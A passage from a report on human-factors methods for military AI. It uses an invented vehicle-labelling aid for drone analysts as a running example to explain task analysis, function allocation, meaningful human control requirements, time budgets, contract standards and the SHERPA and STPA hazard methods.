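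The map also shows a conflict between two of the values, because both depend on the same function. Suppose that in the earlier example a stricter setting cuts the share of civilian vehicles that the aid mislabels as military from 5% to 1%, but also cuts the share of military vehicles it recognises from 90% to 75%. In each shift, the aid would then mislabel about 10 civilian vehicles instead of 49, but miss 5 military vehicles instead of 2. The map cannot settle which setting is better, so someone with the authority to weigh the risk to civilians against the risk to friendly troops has to decide. The concept phase is a good time to identify that person.

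Naikar and colleagues set out nine steps for building such a map. The analyst first settles the purpose of the analysis, the limits on the project's resources, the boundary of the work, the kind of constraints that govern it (mostly physical laws, or mostly rules and intentions) and the available sources of information. The analyst then produces three drafts, using field observation, walkthroughs, interviews and table-top analysis to improve the second, and finally validates the result. The choice of boundary deserves more discussion than it usually gets, because a map drawn around the ground station would leave out a strike on a bus.

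### The early-warning aircraft

In work published in 2001, Neelam Naikar and Penelope Sanderson used work domain analysis to evaluate competing design proposals when Australia was choosing an airborne early-warning and control aircraft, which carries a large radar and a crew who direct other forces. The map this method produces suits the job because rival designs differ in their hardware but have to serve the same purposes. Evaluators can trace a weakness in one proposed subsystem upward through the map to see which functions and values would suffer, which scoring each subsystem against its specification would not show.

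It is harder to establish what the analysis changed, because a government runs a tender only once and nobody can say whether Australia would have chosen differently without it. Ten years later, Naikar judged that such uses had made an impact in industry and contributed something that standard techniques did not, but that they lacked empirical evaluation. The defence laboratory went on to use the wider framework to design the crew's team structure for the same aircraft, and by 2005 it could not keep up with requests from other projects. Customers evidently found the work useful, but this does not show that they got a better aircraft.

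Other evidence is mixed. Controlled experiments have found that screens designed from such maps can lead to better performance than existing ones, including in military systems, but those experiments test the screen as much as the map. *Using work domain analysis to evaluate the impact of technological change* (2011) describes a case where the method linked particular changes in a system to gains and losses in its overall performance. In *Selecting Measures to Evaluate Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, Crone tested whether a constraint-based or a task-based method picked out measures more sensitive to a modification of one aircraft system. Aircrews flew tactical missions in an advanced simulator with and without the modification, and two experiments found no significant difference between the methods. On this report's grading scale, this evidence is *limited* for validity and *close* for use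 with military AI.

Skill is the other constraint. In 2005 the people who could do cognitive work analysis were mostly those who had helped to develop it or could learn from someone who had, and even they found it slow. In 2011 Naikar still described it as hard to learn and to do well. A project without someone skilled in the method can usefully spend an afternoon sketching the five levels on a whiteboard with two analysts and a lawyer, but it shouldn't present the sketch as a validated model.

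### Interviews about hard decisions

Experts are poor at listing what they know but much better at recounting what they did. The critical decision method, which the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s through work with fire commanders, therefore builds the interview around one real incident in which the expert's judgement mattered. The interviewer and the expert go over the incident several times. The expert first tells the story, then the two of them put it on a timeline and mark the points where it could have gone another way. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, what it brought to mind, what else they considered and what they wished they had known. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a novice would have done.

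Suppose a sergeant recalls deciding that three lorries in a row were not a military convoy. When asked why, she says they had stopped at the flour mill, as lorries did every Thursday. She knew this pattern from the previous month's footage, so an aid that labels each vehicle only by its appearance could not use it. This gives the project a reason to require that analysts can call up earlier footage of the same place without leaving the screen.

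The critical decision method has a serious weakness in this kind of work, because analysts can recount only the mistakes they know about. An analyst who reported a bus as an armoured vehicle may never have heard what happened next. People also tend to remember events as more orderly than they were. Interviews therefore need support from observation of ordinary shifts and from records of past errors. Naikar has worked on applying the method to safety in the F-111 strike aircraft, so it has some record with military crews. But analysts who have never used an AI aid can describe only the job they do now, and the aid will change that job.

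### Repertory grids

An interview can show how one expert thinks, but it is less good at revealing that a lawyer, an engineer and a sergeant mean different things by "control". Such differences can stay hidden until they disagree over a test result. The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly published in 1955 for research on personality, brings them out. The interviewer shows three concrete examples and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer and its opposite form the two ends of a scale, called a construct. The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three, and the interviewee then rates every example on every scale.

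Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) brought the technique to military AI in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*. They interviewed twelve experts from Australia and the Netherlands for two hours each: four from human factors, four from engineering and AI, three philosophers and one from the military. After practising on four animals, the experts compared eight systems, ranging from an ordinary car and a remotely piloted Reaper drone to a munition that hunts for radars, a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet and an agent that spreads disinformation. They rated all eight from 1 to 5 on each of their own constructs and on moral permissibility, which the researchers had added.

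The experts produced 156 constructs. The researchers sorted 111 of them into 17 shared categories, such as autonomy, destructiveness and the timing of control. Another 26 were each mentioned by only one person, and the researchers set the rest aside as unclear. No category came up in all twelve interviews. The overlap between two experts averaged 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no shared constructs and 1 means identical sets. Two people who each named ten constructs would score about 0.18 if they had three in common.

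Experts who used the same word did not always mean the same thing by it. Their ratings on the timing of control were fairly close, but those on trust and moral sensitivity varied widely. A requirement that operators should "trust" a system is therefore likely to mean something different to each person who signs it. The possibility of aborting an action, which is central to NATO's governability principle, came up only twice. The experts may still have thought it important, since the procedure draws out whatever distinguishes the eight systems being compared. This suggests that a project team should add the topic to the list themselves.

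The method partly explains the low overlap. The researchers asked for differences, showed the experts a diagram meant to encourage varied perspectives, and grouped the answers by hand. They note that no other repertory grid study they know of has used the same measure, so it is unclear whether 0.18 is unusual. They turned the categories into a map of design choices and call the technique effective for problems like this one, but they did not test whether a second team would find the same 17 categories or whether the map improves a design. For this purpose the grade is *untested, untested, no*.

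A small grid can still be very useful to a project. For the example system, the team might interview two analysts, a commander, a lawyer and an engineer about six ways of identifying a vehicle, from a lone analyst with binoculars to a fully automatic report. This would take about ten hours of interviews, plus time for sorting. The interviews might show that the commander calls an arrangement "checked" whenever a person has clicked on it, while the analysts do not. The team would then know about the disagreement before it affects the contract.

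### Australia's ethical-risk tools

The Australian method, which has five facets and twenty topics, came out of a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019 with 104 attendees from 45 organisations. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) phrases the facets as questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully and how they record its actions. It also adds three tools, none of which is official Australian policy.

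The first is a six-item checklist. The team describes the military context, the decisions the AI will support, and how the AI fits in with its operators and resists misuse. The team then names the ethical framework it is using, brings in subject experts, and verifies and validates the system. Every item except verification and validation can begin in the concept phase.

The second tool is a risk matrix with a row for each activity and columns for the ethical issue, the risk, the actions, the timeline, the outcome, the person responsible and the status. For the vehicle-labelling aid, the issue in one row might be that pickup trucks in one region are wrongly labelled as military. The action might be to review training footage with analysts who know the region, with a named engineer responsible and a date set. The matrix is weak in its risk column, where teams are told to estimate the risk "to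 the project objectives". The report's completed example is about unjust bias, but the outcome listed is lower risk to the project, such as more buy-in from stakeholders. Teams should add a column for who could be hurt, such as the people in the pickup trucks, and how badly.

The third is a draft Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which a contractor would write for programmes whose ethical risk is above "a certain threshold". It is the most useful of the three for human factors because the contractor has to explain how the software works with its operators and at which design milestones tests will check that the equipment, training and personnel skills fit together. The plan also informs the legal review of new weapons. In the concept phase the ministry has no contractor yet, but it can decide to require such a plan and set the threshold.

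### What the trial found and missed

Gaetjens and colleagues carried out the first formal application of the method. They analysed an imagined command system that extended a real research prototype. At an exercise in 2018, a single operator had used the prototype to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, work that would normally take about 68 people. One person did the analysis in about eight weeks, first drawing on documents, a demonstration and interviews with six experts, then working through all twenty topics and writing seven scenarios. The trial used parts of the checklist but not the risk matrix or the contractor's plan, so it provides no evidence of how well those two work.

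It did produce findings that a designer could use. If the system hides information from an operator under stress, someone must decide what to hide, and it becomes less clear what the operator can fairly be held responsible for. An operator who can choose only from a fixed menu of missions may see a better option and be unable to take it. For the defence department as a whole, the analysis identified a need for policies on accountability, training and data, though there had been no time to check which policies already existed. The study was of an imagined system, but comments from operators who had used a real prototype in the exercise were valuable and revealed the most concrete problem. They reported that the module guiding them through a weapons engagement did not always make clear which of several engagements it was referring to. Gaetjens and colleagues point out that a mistake there could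 leave an operator liable for war crimes.

Gaetjens and colleagues left safety analysis out of the trial's scope, but noted that such an analysis should consider civilians and enemy combatants as well as operators. They assumed that legal checks would happen elsewhere, and they did not test the scenarios. They also found gaps in the method, including no topic for challenging a system's decisions and no way to tell which of the twenty topics matter most for a given system. The trial was not independent, because Kate Devitt co-wrote both the method and the trial report, and two of the report's three authors were among the six experts interviewed.

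### Who is in the room

Workshops and expert interviews can be criticised for reflecting the views of whoever attends, and the people a military system may harm rarely attend. The Canberra workshop is a fair test of this criticism because its organisers took diversity seriously. Their theory was that more varied participants and more independent evidence make conclusions easier to defend. They collected ideas on an online platform, partly because junior people had contributed more than senior ones when it was used before. The platform helps junior participants disagree with senior ones, but it doesn't include people who may be harmed but aren't taking part.

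The attendance list includes armed services, government departments, universities, arms manufacturers and the International Committee of the Red Cross, but no organisation of people from a place where the systems might be used. Participants still discussed civilian harm, including mistaken attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen, and suggested that AI could help to recognise protected symbols such as the red cross. Informed outsiders can raise the interests of absent people, so the strongest form of the objection fails.

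Gaetjens and colleagues warn that a system trained on Western faces and buildings could cause lives and property in the Middle East to be destroyed by mistake. They then refer readers to two scenarios that explore this sort of risk. In one, women and ethnic minorities miss out on jobs as operators because of a flawed voice-analysis tool. In the other, an operator with an eye condition loses a promotion. Both are injustices, but they happen to defence staff. None of the seven scenarios involves harm to a civilian in the area of operations, and the topic called "data subjects" also concerns the data of defence personnel. Each time the analysis moved from a general concern to a specific case, it shifted towards people its authors knew.

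People absent from the project also have information it needs. A former resident might know that farm lorries travel in convoy at night during the harvest, or that half the bakers in town drive army-surplus vans. An analyst who doesn't know this could mislabel those vehicles, and an engineer is unlikely to think to ask. A simple check is to list each kind of error, who would be harmed by it, and who could describe it from experience.

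| Error | Who bears it | Who could describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian lorry reported as military | Driver, passengers, people nearby | Former residents, aid drivers, groups that record civilian harm |
| Armoured vehicle missed | Friendly troops | Patrol leaders |
| Label that wastes time to check | Analysts | Analysts |

Most projects could fill the last two rows from their own staff within a week. The first takes more effort. Former residents may have outdated knowledge or be loyal to one side, contact with people still in the district could endanger them, and the ministry may not yet know where it will use the system. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems, since an interviewer can ask about harvest traffic without mentioning a drone. None of the studies described here tried such interviews, so there is no evidence yet of how much interviewing improves a design. A team that finds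 nobody for the first row should record the gap in the assurance case, next to any claim that the aid's errors do not harm one group of civilians more than another.

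## Assessment phase: dividing tasks between people and machine and writing testable requirements

The concept phase produces an account of the work and of the people it may harm. The assessment phase needs a much more detailed description of the job than a work domain map gives, because the project must now divide that work between the analyst and the aid and write requirements that a trial can test.

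### Hierarchical task analysis

Hierarchical task analysis breaks a job into goals and each goal into smaller ones. The British psychologist John Annett and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s for training operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Annett explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003) that the method starts from goals because people doing complex work reach the same goal in different ways, so a list of actions alone can mislead.

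Each unit of the analysis, called an operation, has a goal, an input that starts it, an action, and feedback that tells the person whether they have reached the goal. A plan gives the order of the operations, which may be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on circumstances, or two operations at once. For the example system, the top levels might look like this:

- 0 Report military vehicles in the district
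- 1 Find vehicles in the footage
- 2 Give each vehicle a label
- 3 Check each military label
  - 3.1 Notice the label
  - 3.2 Read the label and confidence score
  - 3.3 Cross-check against other evidence
  - 3.4 Decide whether the label is right
  - 3.5 Accept, correct or reject it
- 4 Send the report
- 5 Watch for signs that the labelling is going wrong

The list does not specify whether a person or a machine does operations 1 and 2. Under the plan, operations 1 and 5 run throughout the shift, while operation 3 starts whenever a military label appears. An analyst who had to do all three would divide their attention for eight hours, and Annett links such plans with distraction and overload.

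He sets out seven steps for carrying out the analysis:

1. Decide its purpose. Here it is to divide the job between analyst and aid and to find the operations that need a requirement.
2. Agree on the goals with everyone who has a stake in them. For each goal, ask what objective evidence would show success and what failure would cost.
3. Choose sources of information, such as observed shifts, manuals, logs, accident records and interviews.
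4. Draft the breakdown. The parts of each goal should not overlap, and together they should cover all of it.
5. Take the draft back to the stakeholders and correct it, more than once if necessary.
6. Pick out the operations that matter most for the purpose.
7. Propose a remedy for each weak operation and test it.

The third step sometimes calls for an experiment. Annett saw a case in which even skilled operators couldn't say which cue they used for an important decision. Blocking some of their sources of information showed that they were listening to the machinery, not looking at the product. Image analysts may recognise a lorry by how it moves without realising it. If so, a screen that shows a still picture beside each label would remove that cue.

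Without a stopping rule, the team could keep breaking tasks down indefinitely. Annett's general rule is to multiply the probability of failure by its severity, and to stop when the product is acceptably low. Suppose that analysts miss 15 in 100 wrong military labels, but click the wrong button only 1 time in 500. Either error leads to a civilian vehicle being reported as military, so the severity is the same and the product is 75 times as high for missing a wrong label. The team can leave operation 3.5, the click, as it is and break operation 3.3, the check, down further into replaying the footage, opening a reference image and asking the drone crew for another angle. In practice, probability and severity are often estimates, and somebody with authority still has to decide what is acceptable.

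Reviewing the feedback for each operation exposes a different weakness. An analyst who accepts a wrong label sees the same tick on the screen as for a right one and may never learn of the mistake. Annett writes that people commonly underestimate such problems. The project could require the intelligence cell to send its confirmed identifications back to the ground station.

Annett's naval example contains a similar check. When a warship's sonar picks up a possible submarine, the team in the operations room has to find out whether the contact is a known rock, wreck or pipeline. The sonar operator tells the sonar director, who confers with the principal warfare officer. The officer of the watch plots the position, the radar team checks that bearing, and others look along it. Writing down these steps shows who has to pass what information to whom. Annett and his colleagues used the analysis to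 build a scoring system for teamwork.

The method looks easier than it is. In one study Annett describes, students with some training in it analysed how to make a cup of tea or paint a door, and most did it badly. Better training helped, but problems remained. A survey of professional work found that only half the studies stated a stopping rule, and that few explained how their recommendations followed from the analysis. But in surgery, three research surgeons, each with more than eight years' experience, independently broke down the same operations and agreed closely on the subtasks (average kappa 0.89). Annett concedes that direct evidence of reliability and validity is scarce, and that analysts rarely if ever report tests of their recommendations. The grade is *limited, untested, close*. A project can partly make up for this by having two people draft the critical branch separately and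 compare the results.

### Function allocation

Function allocation means deciding which operations people will do, which the machine will do and which they will share. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, begins with the questions of whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. It is seldom both, so people and machines divide most tasks.

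The oldest method is a list of 11 statements about what people or machines do better, published in a 1951 report on air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited, with Chapanis among his co-authors. Read literally, the list recommends automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. It gave people the advantage in perceiving patterns of light, which the vehicle-labelling aid now does. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would become able to do. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a theory that explains why designers automate some things and not others, but doesn't offer it as a guide for engineers deciding what to automate.

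Critics reject what they call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In the example system, once the aid does the labelling, the analyst has the new tasks of judging its labels and watching for patterns in its mistakes. *Requirements for effective function allocation* calls such additions teamwork functions. It requires every person or machine to be capable of each function they receive, and also of performing all of them together, including the teamwork functions. An analyst who can check one label in 32 seconds would still fail the second condition if an eight-hour shift produced 1,000 labels, because checking them all would take 8.9 hours.

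A workable procedure starts with the lowest-level operations from the task analysis:

1. Set aside the operations that law or policy reserves for a person, and those that are too fast for one.
2. Draft several different ways of dividing the rest.
3. Add the teamwork that each division creates.
4. Walk each one through an ordinary hour and a bad one, such as dusk with faulty labels.
5. Compare them on the measures agreed in the task analysis, and record what each one gives up.
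6. Try the best two in a simulation with serving analysts.

Drafting alternative allocations matters because there is seldom a single right one. A 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, summarised in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs between options. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues for involving end users and making the choice early, openly and in terms of risk. A record of the rejected options also provides evidence about responsibility, because it shows who accepted which risk.

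There is little evidence that any one allocation method works better than another. A 1997 review collected practitioners' opinions and found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique, but popularity is not evidence that the resulting systems worked. De Winter and Dodou find that many newer models have limited validity and have been evaluated only in the laboratory, and that some need complicated calculations even for simple tasks. The nuclear regulator's review, which began by screening 8,729 sources, found that many methods published since 1983 are qualitative and descriptive. Such methods can describe a division of work clearly without predicting how well it will perform.

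*Modeling human-automation function allocation* points out that many important attributes of an allocation appear only in detailed simulation or real operations. A team that works only on paper can't observe them, which is the reason to finish in a simulation. This is an argument, not a test of one method against another, so on this evidence no allocation method is rated above *limited* for validity.

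### Comparing divisions of work with team design patterns

Team design patterns give the second step of that procedure some structure. Van Diggelen (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, describes them as reusable solutions to recurring problems in how people and machines work together. In his example, mixed control, the machine does the tasks that raise no moral question, and the person takes over when they detect that a moral decision is needed.

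The table shows four patterns applied to the example system, assuming that a full check takes 32 seconds and that an analyst takes 15 seconds to label a vehicle unaided. In the last row, 200 of the 1,000 vehicles pass close to a village.

| Pattern | Analyst's time per shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aid labels, analyst checks every label | 8.9 hours | Impossible in an eight-hour shift |
| Aid labels, analyst checks military labels only | 36 minutes | Nobody looks at the 2 military vehicles the aid missed |
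| Analyst labels first, aid queries disagreements | At least 4.6 hours | Nobody notices when both make the same mistake |
| Mixed control: analyst checks every vehicle near the village, and only military labels elsewhere | 2.3 hours | Somebody must recognise the sensitive cases in time |

Most suppliers would propose the second pattern because it saves the most labour. But it protects friendly troops less well than the third, and the accuracy figure in a sales brochure would be the same for both. Mixed control puts the analyst's time where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians. Its serious weakness is that an analyst who isn't looking at a vehicle can't notice that it is outside a clinic. Van Diggelen mentions a remedy in which the machine flags morally sensitive situations but leaves the decision to people. The project would then have to test the flagging as well as the labels.

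The division of work is harder to specify in mixed control because it changes during the shift. According to the nuclear review, the US regulator's existing guidance was insufficient for judging what triggers such changes and how operators' roles change with them. A simple geographical trigger, such as a line drawn around the village before the shift, is easier to test than one that responds to the analyst's workload. Patterns are useful because an analyst, an engineer and a lawyer can debate the same four rows before anyone has written code, but they don't show which option to choose or whether the team will work.

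### The six dimensions as draft requirements

Whichever pattern the project chooses, the contract must specify what control the analyst will have. The NATO group HFM-330 adopted six dimensions of control from an earlier NATO team and drafted example requirements for each, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. The requirements use the contractual word "shall", but their thresholds are placeholders in square brackets, which each project must replace with its own criteria.

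The last column below shows invented ways of filling them.

| Dimension of control | What the draft says the system shall provide | Possible wording for the example system |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | "[sufficient freedom of choice]" to affect its behaviour | For every label, the analyst can accept, correct, reject or send it on as uncertain |
| Ability to influence | "[sufficient functionality]" to do so, and a way to limit its effects | The analyst can turn labels off, for one area or everywhere, without asking permission |
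| Time | "[sufficient time]" to understand, predict, decide and act | See the time budget below |
| Understanding of the situation | Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding | Analysts correctly report other vehicles and people nearby in 90% of test scenes |
| Understanding of the system | Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of its state | 90% of analysts can say in which conditions the current version is weak |
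| Ability to predict | Information to predict its behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]" | Analysts foresee at least 70% of the aid's errors in unfamiliar clips |

The clause on limiting the system's effects has no bracket and suggests limits on time, place or permitted actions, so a project could adopt it almost as it stands. The draft also requires training environments in which personnel can learn how the system behaves and where it fails. Another clause requires information about the likely situation during any period when the system will act without supervision. This clause applies to a drone that is expected to lose its radio link, but not to the vehicle aid, which has no such periods.

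Every requirement about the operator also applies to "appropriately trained" people without defining that training. A supplier whose system fails the trial can therefore always say that the analysts weren't trained appropriately. The contract should state the hours and content of the training, and the trial should use people who have had exactly that training.

These requirements mostly concern one person at a screen. The contents list of the group's final report, published by NATO STO, also distinguishes prior from real-time control, single from distributed control, and direct from indirect control. If a planner sets the line around the village, the requirements need to cover the planner's work too.

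### Filling in "sufficient time"

To fill in the time blank, the team measures how long the analyst's operations take and compares the total with the time available. HPOG's *Task analysis*, a briefing note from an oil and gas industry group, describes a similar check at a plant where operators had two hours to rig up a standby pump after a cooling failure. The company used hierarchical task analysis partly to find out whether they could finish in time.

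In the example, the drone keeps a vehicle in view for 30 seconds, after which the analyst can no longer ask the crew for another angle. The operations are those listed under number 3 in the task analysis, and the times are invented averages.

| Operation | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the label | 4 |
| Read the label and score | 8 |
| Cross-check | 12 |
| Decide | 5 |
| Accept, correct or reject | 3 |
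| Total | 32 |

The average check is two seconds too long. The supplier offers to put the reference image beside the label. On paper, this cuts the cross-check from 12 seconds to 8 and the total to 28, which is within the limit.

A large share of checks would still be late. Task times usually cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow cases. If these times follow a lognormal distribution, which has this shape, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, about 35% of checks take longer than 30 seconds and 5% take longer than 43. Analysts take longest over vehicles that are hard to see, such as a lorry under trees or a half-hidden bus at dusk, and the aid is most likely to mislabel those same vehicles. A threshold based on the mean would therefore let the system fail on the checks that matter most.

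Delays grow when several labels appear at once. The 67 checks in a shift take only 31 minutes in total, at 28 seconds each, but they often come in clusters because military lorries, and civilian ones that look like them, often travel together. If three labels appear at once, the analyst finishes the second check after 56 seconds and the third after 84, when the vehicles are long out of view. A tired analyst would take longer still, and the 28-second figure came from people dealing with one label at a time.

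A requirement that allows for all this might read: "In the seventh hour of a shift, with three military labels appearing together, trained analysts shall complete at least 95% of checks before the vehicle leaves view, and shall reject at least 80% of wrong military labels." The second half is necessary because an analyst who accepted everything at once would pass the first half. The wording also lets the supplier choose how to meet the requirement. Nobody can do three careful checks in 30 seconds, so the best solution may be to let the analyst hold the camera on the convoy until they have finished.

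The trial has to be large enough to test the threshold in the requirement. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of checks finish in time, the team needs 59 checks with none late, or 93 with only one late. These figures assume that the checks are independent, so the team should plan for more and spread them over many analysts.

The budget still omits time to predict what the system will do. HFM-330's draft calls for this time, but none of the five operations covers it. An analyst who stops to consider whether the aid usually fails in the current lighting needs a few more seconds, or needs to have learned the answer in training.

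### Getting the requirements into a contract

Defence ministries usually bring human factors into a contract by citing standards. The American MIL-STD-46855 specifies the contractor's human engineering work, including function allocation, analysis of critical tasks and testing. MIL-STD-1472 sets design criteria for the product, including its displays, controls and alarms. Britain's Def Stan 00-251 covers both the supplier's human factors process and requirements on the system itself.

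The time threshold belongs in the system specification because no standard can define how many seconds a corporal needs to check a lorry. The statement of work cites the process standard, so that the supplier has to hand over the task analysis behind its design. The acceptance plan describes the trial, including who provides the analysts and who pays for a second attempt. For software that changes every few months, the contract should also apply the threshold to later releases.

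Buyers should cite only the clauses they need. Much of MIL-STD-1472 covers physical equipment such as hatches, ladders and handles, and a supplier who has to show compliance with all of it will charge for the paperwork. Buyers should also check which edition they cite, because a contract normally binds the supplier to a particular one. MIL-STD-46855A dates from 2011, Issue 1 of Def Stan 00-251 from 2016 and MIL-STD-1472H from 2020, so the drafter should check for amendments or replacements in the American ASSIST database and with the UK's defence standards office before citing them.

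### The charge that human control is too vague

Many people doubt that meaningful human control can support a law or a test. Boardman and McNeish report that the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik and several states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons consider the concept too ambiguous for law-making and lacking a unifying theory. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that attempts to interpret the idea have so far led to diverging meanings. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, add that writers often confuse control with oversight, which makes systems harder to design and evaluate. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for what people do beforehand or in real time, so even a thorough weekly review of the analysts' logs would not count.

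Van Diggelen explains that control is difficult to inspect because it is a relation between people, technology and context. An inspector can detect a banned chemical in a shell, but examining a machine does not show whether people control it.

A project doesn't need to settle the definition. A ministry and a supplier with opposite views on the philosophy can still agree on whether analysts finished 95% of their checks in time. HFM-330 drafted its requirements to drive design and acceptance testing. Using numbers also improves the debate, because a critic who thinks 95% is too lenient can propose 99%, and the engineers can say what meeting it would require.

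The reply largely succeeds for buying one system for one use, but it does much less for legislators. Two states could sign the same treaty text, one setting "[sufficient time]" at 30 seconds and the other at 3, and both could truthfully report that their systems passed. A law built on such requirements would also have to specify who sets the thresholds and on what evidence, and the states disagree on those questions.

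The reply also works better for verification than for validation. A trial can verify that the system meets every requirement in the table, but validating that those requirements add up to meaningful control takes some view of what meaningful control is. For example, an analyst might pass every test and still hesitate to reject labels because the sergeant counts rejections as delays.

Attempts to score control directly run into the same difficulty. Calvert describes an influential account by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions for control. The system must respond to human reasons, and at least one person must be both able to control it and morally responsible for what it does. Calvert and his colleagues score the second condition in automated driving by rating how far each person involved can exert control. Their score improves on a slogan,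 but someone who rejects the philosophers' account has no reason to accept the score as a measure of control.

A project can avoid most of this trouble by making narrower claims that a trial can support or refute, such as "Trained analysts can check and reject labels in time under the stated load." A trial cannot settle whether "the system is under meaningful human control." If ministry policy requires a project to use that phrase, the project should state beside it which definition it has adopted and who approved the thresholds.

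## Predicting errors and hazards before trials

A performance requirement, such as analysts finishing 95% of their checks in time, doesn't identify the ways they might fail. A team can work out many of these on paper, before anyone builds a working screen and while changes are still cheap. With one family of methods, the team goes through the task list and predicts what a person could get wrong at each step. With another, it looks at the people, software and organisations together and predicts how they could cause a disaster, even if everyone follows procedure. Both suit the assessment phase and produce evidence mainly on reliability and governability.

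### SHERPA: errors at a single step

David Embrey introduced SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, in 1986 for the nuclear and petrochemical industries. Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, set out its steps:

1. Break the job down with a hierarchical task analysis.
2. Classify each bottom-level step as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication.
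3. Go through the error modes listed for that type of step and keep the credible ones. There are 24 modes in all, ten of them for actions and only two for selections.
4. Write down the consequence of each credible error.
5. Note the later step, if any, at which the person could recover.
6. Rate the error's probability and criticality as low, medium or high, and suggest a remedy.

The table applies this to operation 3.5 of the example system, in which the analyst accepts, corrects or rejects a label. The ratings are invented.

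| Error mode | What the analyst does | Consequence | Recovery | Probability, criticality | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection omitted | Moves on without answering the label | A military vehicle may go unreported | None | Medium, high | Keep unanswered labels on screen |
| Wrong selection made | Accepts a wrong military label | Civilian vehicle reported as military | None | Medium, high | Show a reference image beside the label |
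| Right action on wrong object | Rejects the label of the next lorry in a convoy | The wrong vehicle drops out of the report | Immediate, if the screen highlights the vehicle | Low, high | Highlight the selected vehicle |
| Wrong action on right object | Clicks "accept" instead of "reject" | Civilian vehicle reported as military | Undo, if the report has not left | Low, high | Move the buttons apart; delay sending by ten seconds |
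| Action mistimed | Clicks just as the aid revises its label | Analyst accepts a label they have not read | None | Low, high | Freeze the label while the cursor is on it |

This operation had a low priority in the task analysis because analysts click the wrong button only once in 500 times. SHERPA gives a reason to reconsider that priority, because the figure is an average and wrong clicks are probably far more common when three lorries drive close together and their boxes touch. The fourth row describes an on-screen version of the problem Chapanis found with flaps and landing gear.

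The error in the second row is the most dangerous, but that row is the least informative. SHERPA prompts the team to record that an analyst may accept a wrong label, but it has no prompt for the possible reasons, such as fatigue, too much trust in the aid or pressure from a sergeant.

The errors a specialist identifies also depend on how they classify the operation. A specialist who treats operation 3.5 purely as a selection considers two error modes instead of the ten for an action, and may miss the errors in the last three rows. The team can avoid this by splitting the operation into choosing a response and clicking it.

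### STPA: unsafe control across the system

Many researchers now think that a list of individual errors is the wrong place to start. Read, in *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, describes a shift from studying how one person interacts with a machine to studying whole systems of people and technology. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes this newer approach. It treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when someone or something that should keep a process within safe limits fails to do so. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete for systems full of computers.

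The *STPA Handbook* explains the basic method and gives examples of each part. The team begins with losses, the outcomes nobody will accept. For the example system, these include the civilian and friendly deaths that a wrong or missing report could cause. It then names the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. Two are enough here:

- H1: the intelligence cell holds a report of a civilian vehicle as military.
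- H2: the cell has no report of a military vehicle near friendly troops.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback they receive. The commander directs the intelligence cell, and the cell directs the ground station. A sergeant sets the analyst's pace. The analyst receives labels, confidence scores and a tick from the aid, and controls its output by accepting, correcting or rejecting the labels. The supplier updates the aid and receives the logs.

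For each control action in the diagram, the team asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe. STPA prescribes four ways to consider.

| How the action could be unsafe | The analyst's "reject" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Analyst does not reject a military label on a civilian vehicle | H1 |
| Given when it should not be | Analyst rejects a correct military label while friendly troops are near | H2 |
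| Given too early, too late or out of order | Analyst changes an "accept" to a "reject" after the commander has the report | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Does not apply to a single click | None |

The last row would apply to turning the labels off, since an analyst might leave them off long after the fault had gone.

Finally, the team writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about. Here are three for the first row of the table:

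- The analyst has learned that the aid fails at dusk. Last week's update fixed that but made it worse on wet roads. The supplier's release note went to the programme office, and nobody told the ground station.
- The sergeant counts rejections as delays, so the analyst lets doubtful labels through.
- The analyst suspects a label but sees that another station has already reported the same lorry as military. That station uses the same aid, which made the same mistake there.

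The third scenario gets worse further up the reporting chain, because the cell holds two matching reports and treats them as independent confirmation. A possible requirement is that every report shall show which version of the aid produced the label, and that the cell shall count reports from the same version as one source.

Applying SHERPA to operation 3.5 would not have revealed any of these scenarios, because the release note, the sergeant's tally and the cell's rule for counting sources all lie outside that step. A team could find the missing release note by applying SHERPA to the supplier's tasks, where it would appear as information not communicated, but only if the task analysis included the supplier.

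STPA has the opposite weakness. In its first row, an analyst who clicks on the wrong lorry and one who clicks as the label changes both count simply as a rejection that did not happen. A careful team might find those details while writing scenarios, but the four prompts don't lead to them. A project with time for both methods could sensibly use STPA on the whole reporting chain first, then SHERPA on the few operations where a slip would lead directly to a hazard.

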